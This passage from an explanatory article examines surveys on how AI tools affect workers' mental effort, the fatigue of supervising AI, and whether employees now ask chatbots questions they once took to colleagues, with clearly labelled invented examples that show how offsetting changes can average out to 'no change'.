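Ranganathan and Ye watched the work as it happened, so their account depends less on memory than a survey does. However, they studied one technology company with 200 employees and had no comparison group, and the company might have become busier in 2025 without AI. Technology is also the industry where AI use is highest. If most frequent users had the same experience, many of them should have told Gallup that their mental effort had risen, and most did not. It seems more likely that this company was unusual than that the users Gallup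 surveyed had come to regard a faster pace as normal.

### Mental fatigue from overseeing AI

For *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed a larger sample, 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies, to look for strain. The researchers are from the consulting firm BCG and the University of California, Riverside. They use "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue caused by excessive use or constant monitoring of AI tools. People who had experienced it described a mental fog, with headaches, slower decisions and difficulty focusing.

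Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of workers who used AI said they had had this experience at some point. That figure includes people who had it only once, so the share affected in a typical week is probably smaller.

According to Fortune (2026), workers who had to oversee AI closely reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. (This 14% is a difference in scores and is unrelated to the 14% of users who had experienced brain fry.) Axios adds that people who used several tools or supervised several agents were most at risk. Many of them were early adopters whom others considered high performers, so brain fry is probably more common among Gallup's frequent users than among occasional ones.

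By contrast, workers who handed routine or repetitive tasks to AI had burnout scores 15% lower than those who did not, according to Big Medium, a design company that discusses the study. Bedard and colleagues point out that these workers' mental fatigue was no lower. They treat burnout as emotional exhaustion, which is separate from mental fatigue. Someone who no longer has to copy figures from one form to another may enjoy the job more but still think as hard as before, since copying figures required little thought. That person could correctly tell Gallup that their mental effort had not changed.

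Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* reports that workers with brain fry made more mistakes, both minor and serious, and were more likely to want to leave their jobs. Support from teams and managers also affected mental fatigue. This resembles Makridis's tentative finding that a clear employer plan for AI was associated with less burnout among frequent users.

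Bedard and colleagues compared different people at one point in time. Jobs that involve a lot of AI oversight may have been demanding before AI, and people who are exhausted for other reasons may blame AI because it is the newest part of their work. A survey question that names a condition and lists its symptoms can also prompt people to recognize it in themselves. BCG sells advice on adopting AI, which gives it a reason to identify problems that better management could solve.

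### What "no change" in effort can hide

A person who finds drafting easier but does more judging can report no overall change in effort. This table shows an invented employee who writes reports every week and rates the effort of each hour from 0 to 10.

| Work on reports (invented) | Hours before AI | Effort before AI | Hours with AI | Effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
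| Checking and revising | 2 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Total hours and average effort | 8 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.4 |

Drafting has become much easier and checking is no harder, but an average hour of this work takes almost as much effort as before because more of it is spent checking. The employee would answer Gallup's question with "no change" if they think of how hard an hour feels, but "less" if they think of the reports as a whole, since hours multiplied by effort have fallen from 44 to 27. If they fill the three free hours with other work at an effort of 5.5, the total returns to about 44.

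Gallup's summary gives the majority's answer, not an average, so relief for some workers and strain for others can't cancel out to produce "no change". People whose work has become harder or easier would answer "more" or "less", which puts them in the minority that the summary leaves out. That minority could include almost half of all frequent users. The summary would be the same if 90% reported no change or if only 55% did, with 25% reporting less effort and 20% more.

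Such a split is plausible. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 36% of employees said AI had reduced stress, while 26% said it had increased workload, stress and pressure. Unless many people gave both answers, most employees had noticed a change, even though the two groups would largely cancel out in an average.

The simplest interpretation is that AI has not changed how hard most frequent users think. This fits Gallup's earlier finding that few employees strongly agree AI has transformed how work gets done, and the small share of working hours that people spend with AI. The survey by Lee and colleagues limits how often increases and decreases in effort could cancel out within a task. Cancelling requires more effort in at least one of the six kinds of thinking, and participants answered "more effort" 299 times in total. Even if each of those answers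 came from a different example, at most 32% of the 936 examples could have involved both an increase and a decrease. Cancelling across the whole week is harder to rule out, because most of the Danish workers surveyed by Humlum and Vestergaard expected to spend saved time on other tasks, some of which may be more demanding.

Gallup could distinguish these readings by asking about drafting, checking and deciding separately. If effort hasn't changed, most people should answer "no change" to all three. If increases and decreases are cancelling out, the same people should report less effort for drafting and more for checking. Gallup could also show how many workers are under strain by publishing the shares who answered "more" and "less", with separate figures for people who supervise AI agents.

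Lee and colleagues suggest another method, experience sampling, in which people answer short questions during the working day. An employee could rate their effort at random moments and note whether they were using AI. This would avoid comparisons with a period they can barely remember. The ratings alone would not separate the effect of AI from that of the task, because people choose when to use AI, but a researcher could randomly assign the days on which they have access to it.

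### Questions that no longer go to colleagues

The strongest claims about AI and colleagues come from MyIQ, a company that sells intelligence tests and cognitive training. It surveyed more than 22,000 employees in ten regions in June and July 2026, according to FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*. Among regular AI users, 74% said they asked a chatbot questions they used to ask a colleague, 59% asked colleagues for a second opinion less often, and 48% said spontaneous conversations had become rarer. TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions* adds that 53% found their work more transactional since they began using AI.

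These answers don't necessarily contradict Gallup's. The 48% who had fewer spontaneous conversations are a minority, and people may not count a quick question as collaboration when they answer a survey. The 74% also doesn't measure how often people ask a chatbot instead of a colleague, so someone who does it once a month could count the same as someone who does it ten times a day. MyIQ cautions that its findings do not establish that AI weakens relationships at work. It has a business interest in the idea that people who rely on chatbots lose chances to sharpen their judgement.

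Estimates of how many people ask AI first vary widely with the survey question. MindLounge's *Who do we ask when we can ask AI?* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey by Clutch, a marketplace for business services, of 669 US workers who regularly use AI. In that survey, 45% took a work question to AI first, 16% to a coworker and 9% to a manager. SurveyMonkey (2026) found that only 6% of AI users went to AI first when they encountered a task, while 58% first tried to work it out themselves. Many of those 58% might still ask a chatbot before they ask a person. SurveyMonkey also found that 23% of AI users had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them, so some of the shift to AI comes from the people who used to answer the questions.

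Embarrassment is one reason people ask AI instead of a colleague. In the Clutch survey, 76% had at least once asked AI something they were too embarrassed to ask a person. But most people seem to have more practical motives. Newser describes a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in which 42% said they used AI instead of a colleague because it was available at any hour, and 17% because it did not judge them.

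AI has also taken over some larger jobs. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20% of 1,106 employed adults said AI now handled at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. One participant in the study by Lee and colleagues used to get several rounds of comments on a text from other people and now asks the AI for alternative versions.

Other surveys found as much collaboration as before, or more. In the Clutch survey, 90% said they worked with colleagues at least as much as before AI, although 57% said AI had created silos in their teams. Workplace Insight's *Greater use of AI linked to more collaborative work patterns, survey claims* describes a survey of more than 16,000 office workers in 16 countries by the research institute of Gensler, an architecture firm that designs offices. The heaviest AI users, about 30% of the sample, spent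 less time working alone and more time collaborating and learning with colleagues. They may hold senior jobs that involve more meetings anyway. Gensler also benefits from the idea that people still need to meet in offices.

### The same hours with different contents

People can take many questions to a chatbot and still spend as much time with colleagues as before. Meeting hours stay level in this invented example, as they did in the Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment.

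| Weekly time with colleagues (invented) | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Quick questions, five minutes each | 60 minutes (12 questions) | 20 minutes (4 questions) |
| Comments on each other's drafts | 60 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Total | 7 hours | 7 hours |

This employee asks colleagues a third as many questions but spends longer commenting on their drafts, perhaps because AI lets everyone produce more of them or because some are workslop. If asked about total time, the employee would be right to answer "no change". Even if commenting on drafts still took an hour, the total would fall by only 40 minutes, or about a tenth, which is easy to overlook.

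The questions workers no longer ask each other may matter more than the time involved would suggest. MindLounge gives the example of someone who asks a neighbour how to freeze the top row of a spreadsheet and also hears that another team is hiring. A chatbot can answer the spreadsheet question but doesn't pass on that news. In the MyIQ survey, 46% of workers said they knew less about how their colleagues think and approach problems, and 38% said new employees had fewer natural opportunities to build relationships. Newcomers may not notice the difference, because they have no earlier period at that workplace to compare with.

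Experiences also differ within a single company. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53. According to MindLounge, employees now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues, and some junior staff asked senior staff fewer questions. But about half of the people interviewed had noticed no change in how their team worked together. One engineer, quoted in Business Report's *When AI becomes your favorite coworker*, liked working with people and found it "sad that I 'need' them less now".

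Records of who talks to whom could reveal changes that a question about total time misses. MindLounge reports that Microsoft researchers studied remote work using email, calendar, message and call data for 61,182 US staff from the first half of 2020. After everyone moved to working from home, the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people from other groups fell by about a quarter, and they made new contacts more slowly. A company could compare the same kinds of records before and after giving AI to randomly chosen teams to see whether people with AI contact fewer colleagues, or the same colleagues about different things.
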